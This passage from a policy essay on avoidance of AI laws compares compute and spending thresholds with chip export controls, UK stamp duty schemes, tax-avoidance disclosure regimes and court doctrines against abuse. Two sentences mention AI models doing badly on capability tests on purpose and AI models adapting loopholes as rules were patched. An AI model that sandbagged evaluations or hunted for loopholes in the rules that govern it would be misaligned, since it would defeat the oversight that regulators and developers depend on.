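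Under the state laws, A can therefore keep the teacher model in-house and sell only student models. A would still be a large frontier developer, and it would have to publish a safety framework and file assessments of the risks of internal use. But the duty to publish a report before release applies only to frontier models, so the public would get no such report on the models it used.

New York's original clause would have closed that gap for A. It would have done much less about B, because duties fell only on "large developers", which Cooley describes as firms that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A small company with a powerful student would not have been covered. The clause also had its own notch, at $5 million. The student in the example costs exactly that much if a dollar buys 10^18 operations, so if computing got cheaper, the same student would fall outside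 the law without any redesign.

There were fair reasons to drop the clause. A regulator cannot easily tell whose outputs went into a model, and much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems, so almost any new model learns something from older ones. Developers can also comply more easily when two states use the same definitions. But New York could have kept the clause for models that a developer distils from its own models. This would have avoided most of the difficulty of proof, because the developer knows what it did.

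### Chips designed to fit the limits

There is no comparable study of bunching among AI models, and the state thresholds are too new to have produced much evidence. American export controls on AI chips provide the best substitute, because a few well-advised companies have been responding to their published technical limits since 2022.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP) (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100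 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992.

Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power and a link of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the newer H100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added lower limits that depended partly on performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The controls now also covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

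Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was 1.3% below its limit, and its density of about 2.9 was about 9% below its limit.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Within the 2022 limits? | Within the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

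To meet the 2023 limits, Nvidia cut the H20's processing performance to 15% of the H100's. This reduction would have hampered a Chinese laboratory training a large model on H20s. But Nvidia also made the H20's memory about a fifth faster than the H100's. The limits did not cover memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around the limits to enable AI, she would control it the very next day. The government left the H20 alone until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that exports needed a licence. It relented that summer, and since January 2026 BIS has reviewed export applications case by case for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Whether the H20 defeated the controls' purpose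 is therefore somewhat harder to judge, because the government changed its mind about how much computing power China should have.

Chinese companies could also get round the controls without a new chip, by renting restricted chips in other countries over the internet. BIS had concluded in an advisory opinion of January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity remotely was not an export (the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Firms such as Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*, 2026).

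BIS closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026, in a rule meant to stop remote arrangements from circumventing the existing restrictions (BIS (2026)). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s. Data centres already providing that much to such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

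The drafters anticipated that operators would split their capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs would count as linked, and to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It published this sound legal advice on the day the rule took effect.

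A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. At 40% of peak speed (an assumed figure), 12,000,000 TPP delivers about 10^25 operations in a year, so each site could slowly train a fairly large model by itself. Combining the sites for one training run would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the rule adds together sites that are networked to work as a whole. Both the technical difficulty and the legal definition therefore discourage combining sites, which was not true of the 2022 limits.

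### Triggers based on the developer

The chip rules were first based on a product's properties, but they increasingly depend on who the customer is. The ultimate-parent test predates the November rule. In May 2026 guidance, BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply restricted chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. A Chinese group therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

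Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a similar change for AI models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would attach duties to the developer, for instance according to its spending on AI research and development, instead of to each model above a computing threshold. They argue mainly that training computation is an increasingly poor sign of what a model can do, and also that some of the risk comes from the company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and its research methods.

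For firm A in the example, a spending trigger works well. Suppose the line is $1 billion a year. A laboratory that spends $3 billion is covered for its teacher model, its student models and anything else it makes, and it gains nothing by moving operations from training to synthetic data. It could escape by spending two-thirds less, but it would probably fall behind its competitors. Schizer recommended that drafters rely on this kind of friction, which is stronger than the friction on distillation because developers want to distill anyway.

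The same trigger fails for firm B. A small company that distils a powerful model cheaply, or improves an open one, spends too little to be covered, and there will be more such companies as this work gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept this gap to spare small firms the burden. That is reasonable if the most dangerous abilities appear first at the biggest laboratories, but less so a year or two later, when smaller firms can reproduce those abilities.

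Spending is also easier to dispute than operations. Accountants can argue over whether a data centre that serves customers by day and trains models by night counts as research, and whether free computing credits from an investor count as spending. A developer could move research to a partner that it does not control, so a spending law needs the affiliate rule as much as a revenue law does. A spending law would also cover companies that spend heavily on AI of little concern, such as software that ranks advertisements, unless it defined the relevant research. That definition would be open to the same relabelling as the EU's high-risk uses.

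New York's 2025 text set a threshold of $100 million in total spending for developers, which the 2026 amendment replaced with a revenue test. Revenue is simpler to verify, but it measures commercial success, while spending better reflects what a laboratory is trying to build.

How a law combines its conditions probably matters more than which conditions it uses. The 2022 chip limits applied only to chips with both a fast link *and* high processing power, so Nvidia could avoid them by reducing whichever mattered less to its customers. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers that exceed both a computing threshold *and* a revenue threshold, so a developer escapes these duties by staying under either. If a law instead covered any developer above a spending threshold *or* any model above a computing threshold, a firm would have to stay below both to avoid it. Such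 a law would cover more firms that pose little risk, so it would need a way to exempt them, perhaps on application to the regulator.

Firm B's student model would still fall outside the rule, since it is small by every measure of size. Only a trigger based on what the model can do would cover it, but a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a capability test.

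## Disclosure rules and closing schemes one by one

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a year to respond to Nvidia's A800 chip, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Tax authorities face a similar cycle. An adviser sells a scheme, the authority learns of it, and Parliament closes it with a targeted anti-abuse rule, which blocks one known scheme or protects one provision. Advisers then design another scheme around the rule. The public's loss depends mostly on how long the authority takes to learn of each scheme and how much work the next redesign requires.

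### Ten years of stamp duty land tax

In 2003 Britain introduced stamp duty land tax (SDLT), a tax paid by buyers of land and buildings. Scotland and Wales have since replaced it with their own taxes. According to Tax Journal's *LTT and SDLT comparing avoidance provisions*, the original statute had no anti-avoidance provisions of note. One of its most exploited features was sub-sale relief. If A agreed to sell a property to B, and B agreed to sell it on to C before completing the purchase, section 45 of the Finance Act 2003 ignored B's purchase and taxed only C's, because B was a mere intermediary. Advisers looked for ways to have B's purchase ignored even though B kept the property.

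| Date | Scheme | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Moving property tax-free between companies in a group, then selling one of the companies | Wider clawback of the relief |
| Early 2006 | Moving property tax-free into a Jersey unit trust | Abolition of that relief |
| December 2006 | Sub-sales and changes to leases | Section 75A |
| 2011 | Sub-sale relief combined with another relief | Amendment in the Finance Act 2011 |
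| 2012 | A sub-sale in the form of an option to buy | Options no longer count as sub-sales |
| March 2013 | A sub-sale that completes in up to 125 years | B's purchase stays taxable, backdated to March 2012 |
| June 2013 | An agreement to grant an option later | Such agreements no longer count either, also backdated |

*PBR 2006*, by Patrick Cannon, a barrister who specialises in SDLT, reports that some taxpayers turned to sub-sales and lease variations after the government ended the relief behind the Jersey trusts. The fixes also affected people who were not avoiding tax. The Law Society of Scotland's *The anti-avoidance drive* warned that the 2005 change could catch innocent transactions, and that anyone buying a company might now need a history of its earlier SDLT claims.

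HM Treasury's *Notices of Amendments* (2013) describes the last few schemes in detail. In one, A sells a house to B for £500,000, and B agrees to sell it to C for £10,000, with completion in 125 years. C, which may be a trust that B set up for his own benefit, pays the £10,000 at once. B lives in the house but claims that section 45 cancels his purchase. C's price is too low to tax, so nobody pays the £15,000 or so that a buyer would normally owe.

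The option schemes show that promoters can get around a narrow fix with a small change. After the 2012 amendment, B could no longer rely on granting C an option to buy. So promoters added a step in which B first *agreed* to grant the option, and they argued that this agreement was the sub-sale. The 2013 amendment then also excluded "an agreement for the future grant or assignment of an option".

Parliament backdated the 2013 fixes to 21 March 2012, when the chancellor had warned that he would use retrospective legislation against new SDLT schemes. The High Court upheld the backdating, according to *Court rejects bid to block stamp duty avoidance crackdown*, a press release from HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. The warning had deterred few people, and the Treasury reported that the delayed-completion schemes became more popular after it. The Finance Act 2013 replaced the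 sub-sale rules entirely.

### Section 75A and the Chelsea Barracks

Section 75A, which took effect on 6 December 2006, does not describe a particular scheme. It compares the tax that the parties paid with the tax on a simple sale. The government rewrote the section in 2007 after finding faults in the first version. The enacted text, in the part of that year's Finance Act headed *SDLT, stamp duty and SDRT* (2007), works in steps:

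1. One person, V, disposes of land, and another, P, acquires it or an interest derived from it, through a number of connected transactions.
2. HMRC adds up the SDLT due on all those transactions.
3. HMRC works out the SDLT on an imaginary direct sale from V to P.
4. If the real total is smaller, HMRC ignores the real land transactions and taxes the imaginary sale.

The price of the imaginary sale is the largest amount that any one person gave for the transactions, or that V received. "Transaction" includes an agreement not to do something, and anything that happens after P has acquired the land. HMRC's *Intention and purpose of the legislation* (2020) notes that the section, unlike other targeted rules, has no "main purpose" test, so HMRC does not have to prove why anyone chose the structure.

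The leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *Project Blue Limited (Respondent) v Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs* (2018), concerns the former Chelsea Barracks in London. Project Blue, a developer, agreed in April 2007 to buy the site from the Ministry of Defence for £959 million. A Qatari bank financed the purchase without interest, as Islamic law requires. On 31 January 2008 the ministry transferred the freehold to Project Blue, which transferred it to the bank, and the bank leased it back to Project Blue. Project Blue claimed sub-sale relief on its purchase, and the bank claimed a relief for Islamic finance on both its purchase and the lease. Both reliefs were meant to prevent double taxation, but together they left no tax due.

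HMRC first asked for £38.36 million, which is 4% of £959 million. The Supreme Court decided by four to one that the two reliefs combined as Project Blue's original return had assumed, but that section 75A closed the gap. The ministry was V, and Project Blue was P because its lease derived from the ministry's freehold. The tax on the real transactions was nil. The largest amount anyone gave was the £1.25 billion the bank had contracted to pay, so the bill came to £50 million, subject to a possible later claim for an adjustment. Pinsent Masons (2018) noted that this was more than the developer would have owed without the scheme. If the rule had only restored the original tax, the failed attempt would have cost the developer little more than interest and fees.

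The dissenting judge, Lord Briggs, would have taxed the bank's purchase without using section 75A, because he thought Parliament intended one charge and could not have intended the sale to go untaxed. The majority thought the piecemeal provisions left a gap, which Parliament had filled with section 75A. The decision came 11 years after the first contract.

Section 75A was less successful outside the courtroom. According to Tax Journal (2021), a judge in the DV3 case remarked that the section would probably have defeated an earlier scheme if the deal had happened a few months later. But in summer 2012, more than five years after the section took effect, HMRC was still dealing with about 6,600 users of SDLT schemes and £500 million of tax at risk. The delayed-completion schemes of 2013 exploited what Tax Journal called perceived weaknesses in section 75A. HMRC thought those schemes failed anyway,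 but proving it would have taken years of litigation, and legislation was quicker.

The lack of a purpose test also has a drawback. Pinsent Masons' *Pre-Budget Report 2006* (2006) predicted that the section would catch normal deals that happened to be taxed less than a direct sale, and it asked for a "white list" of exclusions. The 2007 text lets the Treasury exclude circumstances by order, and it does not apply to savings that come only from the Islamic finance relief. Such exceptions give honest buyers some certainty, but promoters can also build new schemes around them.

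### Disclosure in Britain

Before 2004, HMRC learned of most schemes from tax returns, which taxpayers filed months after the tax year ended. Since then, the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS) has required schemes to be reported when they go on sale.

The duty to disclose normally falls on the promoter, the firm that designs or sells the scheme. HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* gives the promoter five days from first marketing the scheme to report it. The user must report instead if the promoter is abroad and has not reported, if the promoter is a lawyer who cannot disclose the details because of legal privilege, or if the user designed the scheme in-house.

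A scheme is reportable if a tax advantage is one of its main expected benefits and it has at least one "hallmark", a feature that often accompanies avoidance. Some hallmarks are hypothetical. One applies if a promoter could charge a premium fee for the idea, so a promoter cannot escape it by charging less. HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics* (2006) explains that the hallmarks are meant to limit reports to schemes that are new, innovative or of specific concern.

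HMRC then issues a scheme reference number. The promoter passes it to clients, who must put it on their tax returns so that HMRC can identify the scheme's users. A board within HMRC decides whether to accept that the scheme works, challenge it, or advise ministers to change the law. Since 2014 HMRC has also been able to demand the disputed tax from users of a disclosed scheme before any court has ruled on the scheme.

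The fastest example comes from *Tax avoidance* (2012), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. On 5 March 2012, a promoter disclosed a scheme that created artificial property losses. Ministers announced a change in the law on 13 March, and the later legislation took effect from that date. The scheme had been on sale for perhaps two weeks by then.

Speed matters because a promoter needs time to recover its costs. Launching a scheme pays if

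$$f \times t > C$$

where f is the monthly fee income, t is the number of months until the scheme closes, and C is the cost of designing and selling it. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) describes a typical undisclosed scheme that ran for four months and earned about £1 million a month, so it paid if it cost less than £4 million. If HMRC had closed it in eight days at the same rate of income, it would have paid only if it cost less than about £270,000.

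### What disclosure achieved

According to the National Audit Office, promoters disclosed 503 schemes in 2004-05, 607 in 2005-06, 346 in 2006-07 and 277 in 2007-08. The number then stayed between 118 and 177 a year until 2011-12, bringing the eight-year total to 2,289. Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) reported 77 disclosures in the year to September 2013.

The auditors credited DOTAS with real gains. Parliament made 93 changes to tax law to counter avoidance between 2004 and 2012, although some would have happened anyway. HMRC estimated in 2009 that the regime brought in between £225 million and £650 million a year. Large accountancy firms became less active in the market, and small specialist firms took over.

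But the auditors found no evidence that people were using fewer schemes. Promoters sold variations instead, and HMRC had identified 82 versions of the schemes that used partnerships to create losses. When legislation tackled these in 2007, promoters moved on to schemes that created deductions for interest, which put another £1.1 billion at risk. The auditors also noted that narrow fixes make tax law longer and more complex and can open new opportunities for avoidance. HMRC had therefore begun to prefer broader, "principle-based" provisions in some areas. AI models may make it even easier to redesign schemes, since in one experiment they adapted their loopholes as researchers patched the rules.

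A falling number of reports can mean fewer schemes or fewer honest promoters. Pinsent Masons took the 2013 figure as a sign that HMRC was "winning the battle, if not the war". Accountancy Age's *DOTAS 'kiss of death' for tax avoidance schemes* suggested instead that some promoters had switched to structures that did not need a reference number, because having one attracted an investigation. HMRC's estimates support both accounts. The tax lost to schemes sold to individuals fell from £1.5 billion in 2005-06 to about £0.5 billion, but HMRC now says the market is run by 20 to 30 promoters who seldom cooperate. By the end of 2024, it had used powers granted in 2021 to force 48 schemes onto the register.

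Weak penalties encouraged promoters not to report their schemes. By 2012 HMRC had opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to report. It found no breach in most of them and obtained 11 penalties of £5,000 each. Parliament had raised the maximum to £1 million by then, but HMRC had not yet used the higher limit. A promoter also had a "reasonable excuse" for not reporting a scheme if a lawyer had advised that it was not reportable.

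HMRC has since targeted the selling of schemes itself. A stop notice orders a promoter to stop selling a named scheme, and by the end of 2024 HMRC had issued 21 penalties worth more than £41 million for ignoring these notices. Promoters responded by closing their companies and selling similar schemes through other companies with different directors. In July 2025 HMRC published plans for "universal" stop notices that bind everyone, along with a criminal offence of failing to disclose a scheme. The plans went into the bill that became the Finance Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 18 March, according to Ross Martin's *Finance Act 2026 receives Royal Assent*. Tax Adviser's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* reports that the Chartered Institute of Taxation had questioned whether a related proposal, a new hallmark for schemes that disguise pay as loans, would lead promoters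 with a history of ignoring DOTAS to start reporting.

### American listed transactions

The United States had disclosure rules before Britain did. Its Treasury regulations define five kinds of "reportable transaction". These include deals sold under a promise of confidentiality, deals whose fees the adviser refunds if the tax benefit fails, and "listed transactions", which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has publicly identified as avoidance. Both the taxpayer and any "material advisor" must report them, and the adviser must keep a list of clients.

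Listing a scheme does not change the tax law, so the IRS may still have to win in court. But the duty to report also covers any transaction "substantially similar" to a listed one, and the regulations require that phrase to be read broadly, in favour of disclosure. A promoter who added one step to a listed scheme, as the British promoters did with the option, would almost certainly still have to report it.

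The penalties are also harder for a successful promoter to ignore. Under section 6707 of the US tax code, an adviser who fails to report a listed transaction owes $200,000 or half the income from it, whichever is larger, and the share rises to 75% if the failure was intentional. An adviser who made $10 million from a scheme therefore risks $5 million to $7.5 million, while a British promoter in 2008 risked £5,000. A user who fails to report a listed transaction can owe up to 75% of the tax saved, capped at $200,000, or $100,000 for an individual. These penalties are for failing to report, but Australia and New Zealand also penalise the promotion of avoidance schemes, and the National Audit Office thought this might explain why New Zealand has few of them.

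In the United States, the IRS used to list schemes by publishing a notice, which took little time. In *Mann Construction v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court set aside one such notice because the IRS had not consulted the public first. The IRS has since had to list schemes through full regulations, which gives promoters more time to sell a scheme before it is listed.

### Amending an AI statute

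AI laws already provide some ways to update a rule after someone finds a loophole. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. As Gluck points out, the department can only make recommendations to the legislature. If it proposed in December 2026 to count distilled models, and the legislature agreed in autumn 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model that prompted the change.

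New York gave its regulator the power to make rules, which is faster than amending the statute. However, the power to implement a statute may not include the authority to change its definitions.

The European Commission can go further and change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act under Article 51(3) of the AI Act. A delegated act is a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This power works well when technology has overtaken the threshold, but poorly against distillation, because a threshold low enough to include the student model in the previous section's example, at 5 × 10^24 operations, would also include every ordinary model of that size. The Commission's power to designate a single model suits distillation better, provided the Commission knows how the developer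 made the model.

The Commission must also delete a condition from the Article 6(3) filter if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection. Most of that evidence would have to come from providers' reasons for claiming the exemption. Those reasons will not appear in the registration database, so the Commission will have to request them case by case.

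Backdating a fix, as Britain does in tax, would help much less with AI laws. A taxpayer who loses can pay the tax later with interest, but a developer cannot publish a safety report in time for a release that has already happened, and nobody can recall model weights that people have downloaded.

### Who would report an AI avoidance scheme?

For AI laws, learning that a scheme exists is harder than closing it. California and New York require developers to report incidents such as serious harm or a loss of control over a model. A developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold, has no incident to report.

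California's whistleblower rules come closer, but Gluck's summary shows two obstacles. First, the rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but the people who know why a run stopped just short of the threshold are more likely to be lawyers, accountants or engineers who plan computing. Second, the employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Lawful avoidance doesn't break the Act, so a report about it qualifies only if the employee reasonably believes there is such a danger. New York's law has no whistleblower rules.

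The EU's rules are more promising. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 counts lawful conduct as a breach if it would "defeat the object or the purpose" of EU rules, which is close to a definition of avoidance. An engineer who reported that a firm had relabelled a hiring tool to escape the high-risk duties could therefore argue for protection even if the label was technically defensible. But Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to "infringements" of the Act, and a firm could contend that this narrower word excludes lawful conduct. Lawmakers could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether the protection covers reports of avoidance.

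New York's register would miss companies that claim not to be large developers. A large frontier developer must file an ownership statement and renew it every two years. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who has held at least 5% of the company over five years. This would help a regulator check whose revenue counts towards the $500 million test. But a laboratory with two half-owners, neither of whom admits control, would claim it is not a large developer and file nothing.

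Illinois's independent audits, which start in 2028, have the same limit, since a company outside the law has no auditor. But at a company the law covers, an auditor with access to training records could see that the developer trains a powerful model for internal use and sells only models distilled from it. Whether the auditor would report this depends on the audit's scope. If the audit starts from the developer's own list of covered models, the distilled models will not be on it. A drafter could require the auditor to check that list against the developer's records of all its large training runs.

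An employee who uses the EU's channel, or an Illinois auditor with a wide brief, might expose an avoidance scheme, but unlike DOTAS, none of the four laws requires a firm to report one. Such a duty would not be hard to write for the largest developers. The hallmarks could include a training run that ends within 20% of a threshold, a model trained mainly on the outputs of the developer's own covered model, and a project that two companies share so that neither crosses the threshold. Developers already know all of these facts. The duty would have to cover companies somewhat below the main threshold, perhaps through a spending test, because otherwise the firms that avoid the law would also avoid having to report.

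The British evidence applies only partly to AI. Most of it concerns schemes that promoters sold to thousands of people, while the National Audit Office found that large companies usually design their own arrangements. HMRC relies on relationship managers to follow those companies closely, and an AI regulator with a dozen developers to watch could do the same. The EU's high-risk rules will affect many small providers, who are likely to buy similar advice from a few consultants. A DOTAS-style duty on the adviser makes sense there, with a reference number that each client enters when it registers. The penalty should probably be a share of the adviser's fees, as in the American model.

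## Interpreting statutes by their purpose

A targeted fix usually comes after firms have used the loophole. But a court can sometimes defeat a scheme under existing law, even if the scheme satisfied every word, by reading the statute in light of what the legislature wanted it to do. This is called purposive interpretation. Textualists reject it and apply the ordinary meaning of the words, whatever the drafters intended, leaving the legislature to close any gap.

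### A company that lasted six days

The founding American case is Gregory v. Helvering, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had simply handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend of about $133,000. In September 1928 she took a longer route:

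1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, which passed the Monitor shares to her.
4. She sold them at once for $133,333 and reported a capital gain of $76,008, which bore a lower rate of tax.

Under the tax law of the time, shareholders owed no tax on shares they received under a "plan of reorganization". The law defined a reorganization to include a transfer of assets from one company to another that the first company's shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. The transfer to Averill fitted that definition exactly, and the tax tribunal that first heard the case ruled for Gregory.

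The appeals court reversed the ruling, but it did not object to her motive. The judges wrote that if Congress had meant to cover what she did, "it is of no consequence that it was all an elaborate scheme" (*Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era*, 2023). The Supreme Court agreed, and accepted that anyone may reduce their taxes by legal means. It asked whether what she had done, apart from the tax motive, was what Congress meant the statute to cover. Congress had wanted to let businesses reorganise without being taxed. Averill had no business and was never meant to have any, so the Court treated the shares as a dividend.

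In this ruling, the Court may only have been deciding what the word "reorganization" means, or it may have claimed a general power to disregard empty transactions. American judges were still arguing about which it did in 2026.

### Ramsay and Halifax

British courts came to a similar position much later, in W. T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners, which the House of Lords decided in 1981. Ramsay, a farming company, had a taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to create a matching loss. It made two loans at 11% interest, with a right to change the rates once. It then cut one rate to zero and raised the other to 22%, which shifted value between its assets so that it could claim a loss on one and a tax-free gain on another. The loss and gain cancelled out, so Ramsay's only real loss was the cost of the scheme.

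The judges held that where someone plans a series of steps to work together, a court may tax the series as a whole. Later British courts restated the test as whether the statute, read in light of its purpose, applies to the transaction, viewed realistically. The test has limits, and in Mayes v HMRC (2011) the Court of Appeal let a taxpayer keep the benefit of an artificial scheme because the rules on life insurance policies taxed them by formula rather than on real gains.

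The European Court of Justice set a two-part test for abuse in Halifax (2006). Halifax, a bank, could reclaim less than 5% of the VAT on building its call centres because most of its services were exempt from VAT. It routed the building contracts through subsidiaries that could reclaim all of it. The court held that an arrangement is abusive if it produces a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective factors show that its essential aim was to obtain that advantage. The authority may then tax the parties as if the abusive steps had not happened. The court had already applied a similar test outside tax in Emsland-Stärke (2000), to a firm that claimed export subsidies on starch it sent to Switzerland and brought straight back.

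Halifax also held that a finding of abuse cannot by itself justify a penalty, because a penalty needs a clear legal basis. Without one, a firm found to have abused the law risks only an order to comply, which does little to deter abuse.

### Varian and the mismatched dates

Courts can treat gaps in the same statute very differently, as they did with the US Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of December 2017. Its section 245A lets American companies deduct dividends they receive from foreign subsidiaries. Two large companies used that deduction in ways Congress probably did not want.

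Suppose a foreign subsidiary earns $100, pays $15 in local tax and sends the remaining $85 to its American parent. If the parent claims a credit for the $15, section 78 of the tax code treats the parent as having received another $15 in dividends, so that the American calculation starts from the full $100. Without a correction, the new section 245A would have let the parent deduct this extra dividend, which nobody actually pays, and also claim the credit.

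Congress did correct section 78, but the correction had a different start date from the deduction. The deduction applied to distributions made after 31 December 2017, while the correction applied only to subsidiaries' tax years *beginning* after that date. Varian, a medical equipment maker, had a tax year that ran from 30 September 2017 to 28 September 2018. For most of that year, the deduction applied but the correction did not yet.

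In *Varian Medical Systems v. Commissioner* (2024), the US Tax Court allowed the deduction because the text was plain. The government argued that the result gave a windfall to a small group of companies. The judges replied that courts may depart from clear words only to avoid an absurd result, and that this one was merely odd. They also found signs that Congress had chosen the mismatched dates, since it adopted the House's version of the bill instead of the Senate's, which had matching dates. However, the court reduced Varian's foreign tax credits.

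Varian then lost almost two-thirds of the deduction because of the statute's wording. The deduction is available only for shares "held by the taxpayer" for a minimum period, and Varian owned 13 of its 22 relevant foreign companies through other foreign companies. The U.S. Tax Court held in *Varian Medical Systems, Inc. and Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026) that a parent does not "hold" what its subsidiary owns. Bloomberg Tax's *Varian Owes $7 Million After Tax Court Sunk Dividend Deductions* (2026) reports that the company owed $7.3 million for the year.

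### Project Soy

Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, used the same deduction but a different gap. American owners normally pay tax each year on much of what their foreign subsidiaries earn, but only if they still own the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year. Tax law also treats the gain on selling a foreign subsidiary as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's accumulated earnings. A company that sold a subsidiary shortly before its tax year ended could therefore use the subsidiary's untaxed earnings to turn the gain into a deductible dividend.

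Liberty Global's American company controlled a Belgian holding company, TGH, which owned the operating business, Telenet Group. The opinions in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) describe the plan, which the company called Project Soy:

1. On 26 December 2018 Telenet Group cut the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave TGH a money claim against it.
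2. TGH took direct ownership of a finance company that had lent money to Telenet Group, for a price of $4.
3. Telenet Group changed its legal form, so American tax law began to treat it as a separate corporation and not as part of TGH. On paper, TGH had exchanged the business for shares and debt at a gain of $4.6 billion.
4. A British subsidiary sold TGH to the group's British parent, making a gain of $2.4 billion.

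The paper earnings were large enough to turn the whole $2.4 billion into a dividend, which the company deducted. The company had sold TGH on 28 December, three days before the year ended, so no American owner owed tax on the paper earnings either.

The US Treasury had issued a regulation in 2019 to close the gap, backdated to January 2018. Liberty Global paid the tax, then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial court struck the regulation down in 2022 because the Treasury had not consulted the public first. The government then turned to the economic substance doctrine, which grew out of Gregory.

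### Section 7701(o) and the word "relevant"

Before 2010, appeals courts disagreed about what the doctrine required. Some upheld a transaction that had either a real economic effect or a business purpose, and others demanded both. Congress settled this in section 7701(o) of the tax code. For any transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", a taxpayer must now meet both conditions:

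- the transaction changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax;
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from federal income tax.

Congress also added a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, which rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. It did not say when the doctrine is "relevant", and the section requires courts to decide that as if Congress had never enacted the section.

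Liberty Global admitted that its first three steps met neither condition. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because each step followed the code and some were ordinary business choices, such as setting up a corporation. In April 2026 the appeals court rejected that argument by two votes to one. Judge Murphy, writing for the majority, held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. For decades, courts had disregarded transactions that met the literal terms of the code, and section 7701(o) adopts that body of law. Congress can still choose to reward a transaction that lacks economic substance, but Liberty Global had not argued that Congress meant to do so here.

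The majority answered the argument about ordinary steps by relying on the definition of "transaction", which includes a series of transactions. The company had carried out all four steps within four days, and it conceded that it would probably not have taken the first three without the fourth. The judges therefore assessed the steps together. They reasoned that if one ordinary step protected the rest, advisers would add one to every scheme.

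Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the word "relevant" would be redundant if the doctrine applied whenever a transaction failed the two conditions. She examined the cases from before 2010 and concluded that courts had used the doctrine only where a tax provision depended on a term about economic reality or motive, such as "reorganization" in Gregory and "indebtedness", "loss" or ownership in other cases. A company's choice of when to sell a subsidiary or how to classify it does not depend on such a term. She also noted that the government would have taxed the paper earnings if the sale had taken place on 31 December, and asked how the same earnings could be artificial three days earlier.

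Her reading gives advisers a clear rule, but it would tend to protect any avoidance scheme built entirely from formal steps, which are the easiest to arrange. The majority's rule covers such schemes, but it depends on whether a court can work out Congress's purpose from a long and technical act.

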